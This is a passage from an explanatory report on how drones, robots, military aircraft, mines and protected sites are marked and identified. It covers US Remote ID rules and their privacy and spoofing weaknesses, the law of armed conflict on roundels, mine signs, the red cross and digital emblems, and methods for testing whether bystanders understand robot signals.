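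Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and his shop, RaceDayQuads, challenged the rule in court. They argued that it amounted to constant warrantless surveillance and so violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. One argument listed on their lawyer's website, Rupprecht Law, is that the rule involves a warrantless search of the curtilage, the land immediately around a home.

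In July 2022, the court rejected Brennan's request to strike down the whole rule. The judges reasoned that people almost always fly drones in public, and that someone who flies a drone in the open air has no reasonable expectation of privacy in its location or their own. Drones don't have to broadcast when they are indoors or inside a netted enclosure. The judges also noted that the rule doesn't permit storing Remote ID data for later searches.

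The court did not decide whether every use of the data would be lawful. Brennan suggested that police might track pilots continuously or locate them at home, but he had not shown that this had happened to him or was about to. The court left room for a pilot to challenge how the rule applies to particular flights, in a passage that the trade publication Inside Unmanned Systems quotes. A pilot who flies from a fenced back garden would have a stronger case than Brennan had.

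The ruling settles whether the government may require the broadcast, but leaves open whether every passer-by should be able to read all of it. The agency compares Remote ID to a number plate, although a number plate doesn't show where the driver is. But a driver is usually in the car, where people nearby can see them, so showing a drone pilot's position gives people on the ground roughly what they would have if the pilot were on board.

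A compromise would be to encrypt the pilot's exact position so that only police could read it, and to give everyone else a position rounded to, say, 200 metres. This would make it harder to rob or confront a pilot, but it would also make the broadcast much less useful to the householder, who would have to rely on the police to find the pilot. The police may not have the means to do so, which strengthens the case for showing bystanders the exact position.

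### False and missing broadcasts

Part 89 requires manufacturers to make the transmitter resistant to tampering and to include error correction, which repairs messages garbled by interference. Its performance requirements don't include a digital signature, which would let a receiver check that a message came from the drone it names. The format is public and the radio frequencies need no licence, so a person with a cheap Wi-Fi board and some skill could broadcast messages for a drone that doesn't exist or copy the serial number of someone else's drone.

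A prankster could use this to fill an app with imaginary drones near an airport. More seriously, someone could fly over a garden while broadcasting a neighbour's serial number, and police checking the register would then trace the drone to an innocent person. In war, medical aircraft can identify themselves electronically, and a false identity can get people killed.

The manufacturer could store a secret key in each drone for signing its messages and publish a matching key that any app could use to check the signatures. The signature would have to cover the time and position as well as the serial number, or somebody could record a genuine message and replay it elsewhere. Signing would make the messages longer, and somebody would have to manage the keys for hundreds of thousands of drones. Until drones sign their messages, police should treat a serial number as a lead, not proof. They can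 check whether the registered owner has such a drone and was near the reported control station at the time.

People with something to hide can also avoid broadcasting by disabling a drone's transmitter or building a drone without one. The law against this won't stop someone who is already breaking another law. The agency hopes the rule will still help by separating drones that comply from those that might be a threat.

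Whether a householder has good reason to call the police about a drone that doesn't broadcast its identity depends on how many drones are legally exempt. Suppose that of every 100 drones flying over gardens in a town, 55 broadcast, 35 are light enough to be exempt and 10 break the rule. The householder's app shows nothing for 45 of them, and only 10 of those 45 are breaking the rule. If the weight limit were lowered so that 30 of the exempt drones also had to broadcast, and did, 10 of the remaining 15 silent drones would be breaking the rule, and the householder would have good reason to call the police about a silent drone.

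### What police can do with it

In *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the rule was working in practice. GAO found that the tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was developing an interface to give police registration details, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app to connect to it, but GAO found that neither agency had a plan or timeline for releasing its tool.

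GAO said in a blog post that finding the operator is one of the biggest problems for police who respond to unauthorised drone flights. Remote ID should help with this, but local forces may lack the equipment or staff to receive the broadcasts.

Several months after the report, New Jersey residents reported mysterious drones night after night. East Brunswick's police department told Fox News that it was unaware of any FAA databases available for Remote ID. This is only one department, but it was in the middle of the country's best-known drone scare, more than a year after pilots had to comply with Remote ID.

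The 2024 findings may be out of date, because agencies can release an app or train officers quickly once they decide to. Police response times are harder to change, and an officer who arrives 20 minutes after a call will often find that the drone has landed and stopped broadcasting. Police could place fixed receivers around sites such as airports and stadiums, but nobody will install them to protect an ordinary garden, where the householder's screenshot may be the only evidence.

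### European and British rules

The EU has required direct remote identification, its term for the radio broadcast, since January 2024. The requirement covers most drones with a class label from C1 upwards, and higher-risk flights in the EU's "specific" category. The biggest difference from the American rule is that the drone broadcasts its operator's registration number as well as its own serial number. If a company flies three drones over a street, people there can tell that they belong to the same operator.

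The EU registration number comes with three extra characters that the operator keeps secret. When the operator enters the number into a drone, the software uses these characters to check that the number is valid. This makes it harder to enter somebody else's number into an ordinary drone, but a home-made transmitter can still send it.

The EU also requires internet reporting in airspace that a member state designates as "U-space", where the state expects heavy drone traffic. Operators there must share their identification through a network service, and the public may see part of the information. The United States proposed requiring internet reporting almost everywhere but adopted no such requirement. The European approach would help a householder under a busy delivery route, because she could look up a drone that was already out of radio range.

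Britain's requirement began in January 2026 for most drones with a UK class mark. From January 2028 it is due to cover older drones, and lighter ones down to 100 grams if they carry a camera. The American limit of 250 grams makes sense for protecting aircraft and people on the ground, since lighter drones do less damage. But a householder worried about being filmed cares whether a drone has a camera, and a 249-gram drone can film her garden as well as a heavier one. Britain's 2028 limit fits that concern much better. With fewer drones exempt, one that isn't broadcasting its identity would also be more suspicious.

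### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Most US drone pilots have to keep the aircraft in sight, so the person responsible is usually within walking distance. That will change if the FAA finishes Part 108, its rule on routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule went to the White House's regulatory office for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the 7 December deadline set by Congress. The FAA had published the proposed rule in August 2025, almost a year late.

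The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask for more views on this change. A later GAO report found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

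For a householder, the main change would be the distance to the pilot. A parcel company could supervise flights from an office several states away, and the broadcast position of the control station would then be that of a building she can't visit. It is also unclear whose position should be broadcast, because Part 89 requires that of "the person manipulating the flight controls", and there may be no such person when software flies the drones and one supervisor watches many of them.

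Add-on modules wouldn't be enough for these flights under the present rule, because a pilot using one must keep the drone in sight. Commercial operators also told GAO that broadcasts alone can't supply the real-time networked data that advanced operations need. The United States may therefore bring back internet reporting to manage heavy traffic. If it does, the FAA should decide at the start what the public can see, because companies building a system for one another have no reason to include a page for residents.

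### What identity says about intent

| Identifier | Who can read it | Whom it leads to | What it suggests about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on a delivery robot | Anyone who can see it from a few metres away | Owner, operator or permit holder | The company's name suggests a delivery |
| China's robot code, under the November draft | Anyone close enough to read or scan it | Manufacturer | The model may show what kind of work the robot does |
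| Drone Remote ID in the United States | Anyone in radio range with the app, during the flight | Pilot's position, and the owner's name through the authorities | Current speed and direction, but not purpose |

A pedestrian beside a turning robot can't use any of these identifiers in the second or two she has to react. Knowing that people can trace a robot may make its operator more careful, but that would show up in the robot's behaviour over months, not in any one encounter.

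The householder wants to know why the drone is there, and she can work out most of that from the operator's name. If the app showed the name of a roofing firm and the neighbour's roof had lost tiles in a storm, she could stop worrying. A serial number would identify the drone more precisely but wouldn't help her work out its purpose.

The FAA could publish the names of commercial drone operators while still keeping hobbyists anonymous. By mid-2022, owners had registered 865,505 drones in the United States, 538,172 of them for recreational use, so up to 38% might go on a public list. A company that flies over other people's homes for money has a weaker claim to anonymity than a hobbyist. The list would need only a business name and telephone number, and leaving out addresses would protect the many sole traders who register from home.

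Drones could also broadcast their purpose. The standard that manufacturers generally follow, from the standards body ASTM International, includes an optional text message of up to 23 characters, enough for "Roof survey, 12 Elm Rd". Part 89 doesn't require this message, and nobody would check whether it was true, so someone who wanted to film the householder could type the same words. But the false description would go out with an identifier and a position, so the owner of a drone with a genuine identifier would take a risk by lying.

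Even with a true description, such as "Parcel for 14 Elm Rd", the person at number 14 wouldn't know when the drone was about to descend.

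## Marking weapons, aircraft and protected people in armed conflict

A householder in peacetime can use the identifier that a drone broadcasts to start finding out who is responsible for it, but in war the most important reader of a mark is often an enemy deciding whether to shoot. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers and military aircraft to show what they are, and requires armies to warn civilians about mines. It also reserves certain signs, such as the red cross, for people and objects that nobody may attack.

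### Distinction

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They must also spare combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

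An attacker can follow this rule only if fighters look different from everyone else. Combatants must therefore distinguish themselves from civilians, usually by wearing a uniform or a fixed emblem. In return they have a legal right to fight, so an enemy who captures them may hold them as prisoners of war but may not prosecute them merely for fighting. Combatants who pass as civilians risk losing these protections and endanger real civilians, because enemy soldiers will start to suspect everyone.

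A uniform shows which side a person fights for. The closest equivalent for a civilian machine is the identity of its operator. The law doesn't require soldiers to show their intent, and no army would accept such a duty.

### National marks on aircraft

Governments began painting national marks on military aircraft before any rule required it. France adopted its three-colour roundel in 1912, Germany the iron cross in 1913, and Britain's Royal Flying Corps its own roundel in 1914. In 1922 and 1923 the Commission of Jurists met at The Hague and drafted rules of air warfare, which form the second part of its *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923).

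Under these Hague Rules, a military aircraft must carry an outside mark showing its nationality and military character. The mark must be as large as possible and visible from above, below and either side, and nobody should be able to change it in flight. States must tell one another which marks they use. Crew members wear an emblem recognisable at a distance, in case they become separated from the aircraft. Only military aircraft may take part in hostilities, which include sending back military information for a party's immediate use.

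The drafters also considered how people could trace civilian aircraft. A draft in the US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1923* would have required private aircraft to carry their owner's name and place of residence, much as some US states now require of delivery robots. The final rules let each country decide how to mark private aircraft.

No state ratified the Hague Rules, because governments disagreed about the articles on bombing. The marking rules became binding anyway as customary law, which arises when states behave consistently in the belief that the law requires it. Henderson (2011), in *International Law Concerning the Status and Marking of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, notes that no treaty covers the marking of military aircraft other than medical ones. The customary rule applies only to wars between states (international armed conflicts).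 A government fighting rebels on its own territory may use unmarked aircraft, though it still may not misuse the red cross.

Marking is also part of the definition of a military aircraft. *Military Markings and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022), by the jurist Mateusz Piątkowski for the Lieber Institute, quotes a widely used definition under which a military aircraft is operated by a state's armed forces, bears that state's military markings, is commanded by a member of the armed forces, and is controlled, manned or preprogrammed by a crew under military discipline. An air force jet without these markings therefore does not meet the definition, and it may not lawfully attack in a war between states.

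The crew's legal position also depends on the marks. Piątkowski calls them a "protective umbrella" because they show that the people flying the aircraft, including remote pilots, are combatants even if they aren't wearing uniforms. He also argues that a uniformed crew attacking from an unmarked aircraft might lose combatant status, since in the air the aircraft's marks serve as the uniform. This is his own opinion, and a state whose pilots were tried on that ground would contest it.

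### Grey paint

Bright national marks make camouflaged aircraft easier to see, so some air forces mute them. By the time Germany invaded in 1939, Poland had left the white out of the red and white checkerboards on the underside of its aircraft, so that they blended in with the blue paint. Today the British and US air forces, among others, paint their marks in grey or muted colours. This seems to contradict the Hague requirement that marks be as visible as possible, but no state has protested.

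Governments have stayed silent because any that objected would have to repaint its own aircraft. Their silence has changed the rule in practice, so that an aircraft now needs only to carry some mark somewhere, even if an enemy pilot is unlikely to notice it.

Few people are close enough to recognise even a bright mark. A person with normal sight can recognise a shape about as complex as a letter when it spans roughly a twelfth of a degree, as a 60-centimetre roundel does at about 400 metres. Modern fighter pilots often fire at targets tens of kilometres away, and a large drone can fly several kilometres above the people it is watching.

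The marks therefore matter most at close range or on the ground. If an aircraft crashes or lands in the wrong country, its paint is evidence of its nationality and military status, which may determine how the captors treat its crew. Piątkowski adds that paint still works when electronic identification fails or the enemy jams it.

A US Air Force pamphlet from 1976, no longer in force, accepted that marks might be unnecessary where only one state's aircraft were flying. Henderson rejects the idea that an aircraft's distinctive outline could replace marks. The outline would have to be unmistakable from above, below and each side, and only one country could fly the type. Even then, the argument would fail as soon as an enemy captured one of the aircraft and used it. The case is even weaker for small drones, because both sides may buy the same model from the same shop.

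### Drones large and small

The marking rule also applies to drones. The definition covers aircraft that a crew "preprogrammed", so an aircraft that flies itself needs the same marks as one with a pilot. The marks don't have to show whether software or a person is controlling the aircraft, so military law has no equivalent of the marker lamp on a self-driving car.

Whether military drones are marked depends on their size. According to Piątkowski's 2022 survey, in the war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2 drones carry air force markings, and Russia's Orion and older Tu-141 drones carry the red star. Smaller drones, such as Russia's Orlan and the commercial drones that both sides fly, have not carried military markings.

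Henderson had found a similar pattern in photographs of drones that the United States, Britain and Australia flew in Afghanistan. Most had marks, but some of the smaller ones did not. Marking varied even among drones of the same type. One Australian ScanEagle carried a faint kangaroo, the standard military mark of Australian army aircraft, while others had none.

Henderson suggests that a new customary rule may be forming, under which small unarmed drones don't need marks. He points out that a mark on a very small drone serves no purpose in flight. The US Air Force's Wasp III had a wingspan of 72 centimetres and weighed 453 grams. If a 10-centimetre mark fitted on its wing, a person could recognise it from at most about 70 metres, and less easily while the drone was moving.

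The Afghan photographs are weak evidence for such an exception. Henderson himself says the conflict there was at most non-international, so there was no duty to mark. Leaving marks off therefore didn't show what states believed the rule to be in other wars. Ukraine is better evidence because that war is between two states. However, soldiers there also use small drones to drop grenades, which goes beyond the exception for unarmed drones that Henderson had in mind. It is also unclear whether either army believes the law permits unmarked drones or has not thought about it.

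If there is no exception, an unmarked quadcopter that attacks a tank breaks the rule that only military aircraft may take part in hostilities, even though the tank is a lawful target. Armies could avoid the question cheaply by stencilling a mark on each drone. A 10-centimetre mark is so small that it would reveal almost nothing to an enemy gunner or a bystander. It would help the drone's pilots, who could point to it if the enemy captured them and disputed their status.

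Piątkowski also considers electronic markings, a radio or radar signature that shows a drone's military character. Air forces already use "identification friend or foe" systems, but these help them recognise their own side. A signal that enemies could also read would serve the purpose of distinction, but it would help them find the drone and shoot it down, so crews would have a strong reason to turn it off.

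### Aircraft or ammunition

A loitering munition flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then crashes into the target and explodes. In a war between states, it should carry marks if it counts as an aircraft, but the rule doesn't apply if it counts as ammunition, like a shell or a guided missile.

A loitering munition is like an aircraft in that it can stay in the air for a long time, send back pictures and sometimes break off an attack. Under the Hague Rules, sending back pictures for immediate use already counts as taking part in hostilities, which only a military aircraft may do. But a loitering munition also flies one way and destroys itself, as ammunition does. Piątkowski notes that a US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons could place it among guided munitions. That directive governs how the department develops and uses autonomy, so its categories don't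 settle which machines need a roundel.

The most natural test of whether a drone counts as ammunition seems to be whether it is meant to return. That would be awkward to apply to cheap quadcopters, which can drop a grenade and return one day and fly into a truck the next. The purpose of marking is a more helpful guide. Marks help establish the crew's status, but a loitering munition's operators are on the ground, where their uniforms do this. Marks also show who carried out an attack, but little of a painted mark will survive the explosion. Both points favour treating one-way weapons as ammunition, provided their operators wear uniforms.

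### Whether an autonomous weapon must announce itself

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Walsh argued that a civilian machine should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The law of armed conflict has no general requirement that a weapon identify itself to a person it approaches.

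The nearest rule requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". The people who plan the attack must give the warning, and might use leaflets, broadcasts or telephone calls. The rule protects civilians, so a soldier who is the target has no right to a warning. The exception lets attackers withhold a warning when the attack depends on surprise.

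This rule can still limit the choice of weapon. In the ICRC's view, an attacker can't excuse failing to give a warning by saying that the autonomous weapon made it impossible. If another available weapon would have allowed a warning and reduced the harm to civilians, the attacker may have to use that one. The ICRC also wants states to adopt new rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians.

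Communication from the person to the weapon matters more than communication from the weapon to the person. A soldier who wants to surrender has to make this clear to the machine or to somebody watching through it. The law prescribes no single gesture for this. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others only as a request to talk. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands. To a sensor this may look much like a soldier about to shoulder a weapon, and a person's legal status can change within seconds.

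*Guidelines & Key Issues*, written for Ukraine's armed forces by the humanitarian charity Geneva Call, says that when enemy soldiers surrender to a drone, its crew should, where feasible, use it to give them instructions for surrendering safely. These instructions are the closest military counterpart to an awareness signal, because a soldier who has raised both hands needs to know that the crew has seen and understood the gesture, and where to walk next.

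### Mines

A mine explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near, and nobody decides at that moment who will be hurt. The ICRC calls mines that work this way rudimentary autonomous weapons, and armies have used them for more than a century. Mines are hidden by design, so states have tried to protect civilians by marking the ground around them.

The main marking rules are in *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Armies that place anti-personnel mines by hand have two options. They can put the mines inside a marked perimeter that soldiers monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. The marking must be durable and at least visible to a person who is about to enter. Or they can use mines that disable themselves. These need no marked perimeter, even though up to 10% may fail to self-destruct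 within 30 days and up to one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

Armies can deliver mines by aircraft, rocket or artillery, so nobody is there to put up a fence. If the mines may affect civilians, the army must give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit. It must also mark the area on the ground as soon as it can, when that is feasible.

The protocol also specifies the warning sign:

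- **Shape and size.** It is a triangle of at least 28 by 20 centimetres, or a square with sides of at least 15 centimetres.
- **Colour.** It is red or orange with a yellow reflecting border.
- **Symbol.** It carries the protocol's own symbol, or another one that local people readily recognise as marking danger.
- **Words.** It should have the word "mines" in one of six international languages and in the languages of the area.
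- **Spacing.** A civilian approaching from any direction must be able to see a sign.

The spacing rule is easy to meet at first but hard to maintain. Suppose a minefield measures 200 by 100 metres, people can recognise a sign from 30 metres away, and they should see one while they are still 20 metres from the edge. The signs must then be no more than about 45 metres apart, so the 600-metre perimeter needs 14 of them. If somebody takes one sign, about 26 metres of the edge will have no sign within 30 metres, and a person could walk in there without recognising any warning.

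The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) reported in *Marking and Fencing* (2008) that people often steal or remove signs and fences quickly, and that the public often ignores those that remain. Few specialists thought marking was an effective way to reduce the risk, and many programme managers would not spend scarce money on it.

Local signs also vary. The Lebanese Army's *Identification of warning signs* lists a red triangle with the words "Danger mines", a skull on a red rectangle, red paint on stones, striped tape, any barbed wire and a pile of stacked stones. People who live nearby may know all of these, but a walker from elsewhere could mistake a pile of stones for a path marker. Allowing local symbols makes signs clearer to residents but less clear to refugees and returning families, who may be least likely to know where the mines are.

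Each mine made since the protocol came into force must also carry its country of origin, its month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. These marks help deminers and investigators, but not someone about to step on the mine. Like China's robot codes, they lead to the maker rather than the user. To find out who laid the mine, investigators need the army's records. The protocol requires armies to record where they put mines, keep the records, and generally share them with the other side once the fighting ends.

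Marking mines leaves civilians to notice a danger that somebody else created, and states decided that it was not enough. They adopted the original rules on mines in 1980, found them too weak and strengthened them in 1996. A year later a large majority of states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the ban because they fear a Russian attack, so the rules on fences and signs matter again for them.

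### Signs that protect

Unlike a mine sign, which warns of danger, the red cross signals to an enemy that the people or objects bearing it are not targets. The first Geneva Convention adopted it in 1864 to protect the wounded and those who care for them, and states later added the red crescent and the red crystal with equal status. A medic can make a red cross from white cloth and red paint. D'Cunha and Vignati, advisers at the ICRC, explain that the design is simple partly so that people can reproduce it quickly in wartime.

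The emblem shows a legal protection that already exists. A hospital that loses its flag in a storm is just as protected, but the enemy is less likely to recognize it.

The Hague Rules of 1923 proposed marking churches, museums and monuments with a rectangle divided diagonally into black and white. Today a blue shield marks cultural property, and separate signs identify civil defence workers and installations, such as dams and nuclear power stations, whose destruction could release dangerous forces.

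A painted cross cannot be seen in the dark or on radar. By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that a visual emblem alone no longer gave effective protection. In 1977 states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which includes technical rules for other signals. Medical aircraft can show a flashing blue light, send a radio message or identify themselves electronically, for example to radar.

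A drone can also be a medical aircraft. Henderson mentions Israeli plans, reported in 2009, for a remotely piloted aircraft to carry wounded soldiers. He concludes that it could lawfully display the emblem if it met the criteria, but that combat rescue missions would not qualify. Geneva Call tells Ukrainian forces that drones used for humanitarian tasks, such as evacuation or aid delivery, must be clearly identifiable through markings, lights or transponders where possible. These drones must never switch to military work, because an enemy who sees an aid drone spotting for artillery will stop sparing aid drones.

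### Emblems that sensors can read

Some weapons search for targets without a camera that could recognise a red cross. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery round that searches for vehicles within about 150 metres and attacks without a person's approval. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. Armies use some armoured vehicles, such as the M113, both as troop carriers and as ambulances, and painting a red cross on the ambulances changes none of these three properties.

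Hinck and colleagues, who work at German military institutions, propose emblems that weapons could detect. A hospital's protection would work in this order:

1. The hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal with its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and compares the hospital's position with its own.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected building is registered there and whether the code is genuine.
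4. The weapon sends a signal to a radio tag at the hospital, and the tag replies.
5. The weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the protected zone.

The exchange might begin up to 30 seconds before impact, which could also give people in the building time to get out. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in 30 seconds.

Several of these steps could fail in a war. The enemy, or the weapon's own side, may be jamming the radio link to the database. The signal to the hospital's tag also reveals that a weapon is on its way, which an attacker aiming at a target next door would not want. Ambulances that broadcast their position would be easier to find for anyone who ignores the rules. Hinck and colleagues therefore recommend that moving units use only short-range tags or visual signs.

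The proposal for individual soldiers is weaker. All handheld weapons would carry radio tags, and an autonomous weapon would treat anyone without a tag as a protected person. Mine-layers and aircraft crews also have reasons to avoid marking themselves, but a soldier who removed the tag would immediately gain protection from the autonomous weapon. The rule would need near-perfect compliance from soldiers, who could save their lives by breaking it.

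Another option is software that recognises a wounded or surrendering person by posture and body temperature. This makes the attacker responsible for recognising protected people, whether or not they carry a sign. That is the right principle, but soldiers could learn to fake the posture that makes the software hold fire.

### The digital emblem

Hospitals can also be attacked through their computers, which an emblem painted on the roof does not mark. In 2022 the ICRC reported that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people. Its Digital Emblem Project aims to mark the servers and networks of medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, so that someone conducting a cyber operation can tell that the law protects them. The ICRC stresses that the emblem only identifies what is already protected and creates no new legal protection.

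The emblem is a digital signature, like those that could protect drone broadcasts from forgery. D’Cunha and Vignati describe two requirements that come from the painted cross:

- **No central control.** No international body would approve each use. The authority responsible for a hospital, such as a defence ministry, would decide when to display the emblem.
- **Unnoticed checking.** An attacker must be able to look for the emblem without alerting the hospital, just as a pilot can look at a roof without anyone below knowing.

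The second requirement helps attackers stay hidden, and it is needed because they would not check for an emblem if checking revealed them. The sensor emblem that Hinck and colleagues propose does not meet this requirement, because the weapon signals to the hospital's tag.

Hinck and colleagues also disagree with the ICRC about control of the emblems. They want a central authority, such as the ICRC itself, that could issue emblems and cancel misused ones, even all the emblems of an offending party. Such an authority could act quickly, but cancelling all of a party's emblems would also remove the mark from its genuine hospitals, which the law still protects. A weapon programmed to spare only what carries a valid emblem might then attack those hospitals.

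Without a central authority, the attacker has to decide whose signature to trust. A signature from the enemy's health ministry shows that the ministry vouches for a server, but not that the ministry is honest. The painted cross has the same weakness, but has worked well enough to stay in use for more than 160 years.

The ICRC showed a prototype of the digital emblem, developed with ETH Zurich, in Geneva on 9 July 2026. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies have tested it, and the second phase of testing and refining it for real use will take several years. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists Microsoft, the Swiss and Saudi governments, and the British and Australian Red Cross among the partners.

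Technical work on the emblem is unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, started a working group in July 2025, and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is also involved. States will then have to add the emblem to the law. They could amend the technical annex of Additional Protocol I, which already defines the blue light, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer.

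It is uncertain how much the digital emblem will help. Criminals who extort ransoms indiscriminately have little reason to respect it, and it could show a hostile state which servers to attack to do the most harm. The ICRC reports that cyber operators have said additional markers could provide protection in the "fog of digital warfare", which suggests the emblem could help attackers who want to obey the law avoid hitting a hospital by mistake. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people may have feared in 1864 that marked ambulances would draw more fire, and that the opposite proved true. He gave no figures, and marking may not have protected ambulances in some recent wars.

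### Perfidy and other false signs

Perfidy is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting their trust in legal protection and then betraying it. For example, a crew might paint a red cross on a drone so that enemy soldiers take it for a medical flight and hold their fire, then use the drone to drop a grenade that kills them. This is perfidy because the attack relied on the soldiers' respect for the emblem.

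Misuse of an emblem is broader than perfidy and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. An army would misuse a digital emblem by putting it on the server that directs its artillery, even if nobody ever attacked the server. The Hague Rules, by contrast, called it perfidious merely to put the protective sign on the wrong building.

Enemy markings fall into a third group. The Hague Rules forbid false marks on aircraft, so a crew may not fly into battle under the other side's roundel, and anyone who captures an aircraft needs to repaint it before using it. Piątkowski explains that flying under an enemy roundel is a violation but not perfidy, because the roundel misleads soldiers about which side the aircraft is on without implying that it has legal protection.

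In mine law, *Amended Protocol II* bans booby-traps attached to or associated with protective emblems, wounded people, medical equipment or children's toys. It permits a false sign in one case, since it counts a "phoney minefield", an area without mines that simulates one, as a minefield. The two rules are consistent from a civilian's point of view, because believing a false sign of safety could kill them, while believing a false danger sign makes them take a longer route.

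The definition of perfidy assumes that an adversary trusted something, and it is arguable whether an autonomous weapon's software can trust. If a soldier pretends to be wounded so that an unsupervised drone passes by, and then shoots the drone's crew, the crew never saw the trick. But they relied on the software to respect the wounded, so treating this as perfidy would fit the purpose of the rule.

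States have to punish misuse, because each false emblem makes soldiers less likely to trust a real one. If soldiers at a checkpoint see 200 marked ambulances and none is false, they will probably let the next one through quickly. If two of the 200 had carried gunmen, 99% would still be genuine, but soldiers who had lost friends to those gunmen would stop and search every ambulance or fire too early, harming wounded people who had no part in the crime.

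Punishment deters cheating only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, outweighs the gain. A photograph can prove that someone painted a red cross on an ammunition truck, but Hinck and colleagues point out that witnesses may be unable to see a false radio emblem, and that a drone may never report why it turned away. If the chance of discovery fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be ten times as heavy to deter equally well. The gain would also be larger, because a false signal could stop an attack automatically. An emblem read by sensors therefore needs a reliable log of every broken-off attack, so that someone can check afterwards whether the emblem was genuine.

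### Where the comparison with civilian robots fails

Two lessons from armed conflict also apply on the street. A sign keeps its meaning only if people who aren't entitled to it can't use it, so decorative turquoise lamps on ordinary cars are a problem. People's safety should also never depend on a sign alone.

The comparison with civilian robots fails because the operators have different motives. A delivery company benefits when pedestrians can tell where its robot is going, since both want to avoid a collision, but an army benefits when the enemy can't tell where its machines are going. A military drone that broadcast its pilot's position, as Remote ID requires of civilian drones, would give the enemy a target.

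The temptation to cheat depends on whom the mark helps:

| Mark | Main reader | How its bearer could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| National marks on aircraft | Enemy forces | Leave them off, to be harder to identify |
| Mine warning signs | Civilians | Leave them out, to surprise the enemy |
| Serial marks on mines | Deminers and investigators | Remove them, to hide the supplier |
| Red cross and similar emblems | Enemy forces | Add a false one, to deter attack |

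Armies tend to omit marks that expose them and are tempted to misuse protective ones. Civilian operators are less tempted to do either, and they answer to police and courts. The main pressures on warring states are fear of retaliation and the prospect of trials, often long after the event.

Marks survive in war when both sides gain from them. Each side has wounded soldiers, so each gains if both respect the red cross. Nobody gains in the same way from a drone that shows where it is about to strike, and no rule requires drones to do this. Military practice therefore doesn't justify leaving civilian robots unmarked, because the military reason for hiding doesn't apply on a pavement.

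Civilians in a war zone benefit least from the existing marks. A person who hears a small quadcopter overhead can't tell whether it is carrying a grenade, a camera or medicine, because the same models carry all three. A roundel on its arm would be too small to read. A distinctive light or sound for humanitarian drones would help only as long as neither army misused it. Once a single armed drone copied the signal, people would run from humanitarian drones too. Until civilians can rely on such a signal, it is safest for them to assume that any drone they hear is armed.

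## Testing whether bystanders understand

The amber indicator, ticking sound and spoken warning suggested for the turning delivery robot are guesses until someone tests them on people who have never seen the robot. A useful test shows whether these people can tell what the robot will do next, and how often they make mistakes that could hurt them.

### Naming the dangerous mistake

Before recruiting participants, the designer should write the intended message in one sentence, along with the misreading that would endanger someone. Misinterpretation is among the most common factors in pedestrian accidents, according to ISO's *Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025).

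| Signal | Message | Dangerous misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator on a delivery robot | It will turn left across your path | It has stopped, so you can pass on its left |
| "STOPPING" on a car | This car is stopping | The whole road is safe to cross |
| Turquoise marker lamp | Software is driving | The car has seen you and will wait |
| Flashing lights under a drone | A parcel is coming down here | The drone is about to leave |

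An overall score does not separate dangerous misreadings from harmless ones. Suppose 85% of people read each of two signals correctly. The remaining 15% wait unnecessarily when they misread the first signal, but step into the robot's path when they misread the second. The designer should count the dangerous misreadings separately and decide in advance how many would be too many.

The designer also has to choose which situations to test. Kaß, Schoch and colleagues (2020), in *Standardized Test Procedure for External Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, calculated that an existing scheme for describing traffic allowed 373,248 possible situations. They kept only space-sharing conflicts, which left three basic situations in which the person approaches head-on, approaches from the side, or merges in front of the car.

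They also left out darkness, bad weather, and turns, which indicators already show. These omissions make sense for comparing new signals on cars, but a delivery robot's designer would have to include all three because the robot's indicator is untested.

### Strangers and a baseline

Participants should resemble the people who will meet the machine, and nobody should explain its signals to them. Kaß and colleagues criticise studies that briefed participants thoroughly, and studies in which people rated an encounter without noticing the signal. Their own instructions don't mention signals. After a learning period, the experimenter asks whether participants noticed anything, whether they saw the signals, and what the signals meant.

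By then, though, each participant has already met the car in every situation, so the rest of the test measures what people understand after practice, which passers-by don't have. For a pavement robot, the experimenter should ask these questions straight after the first encounter.

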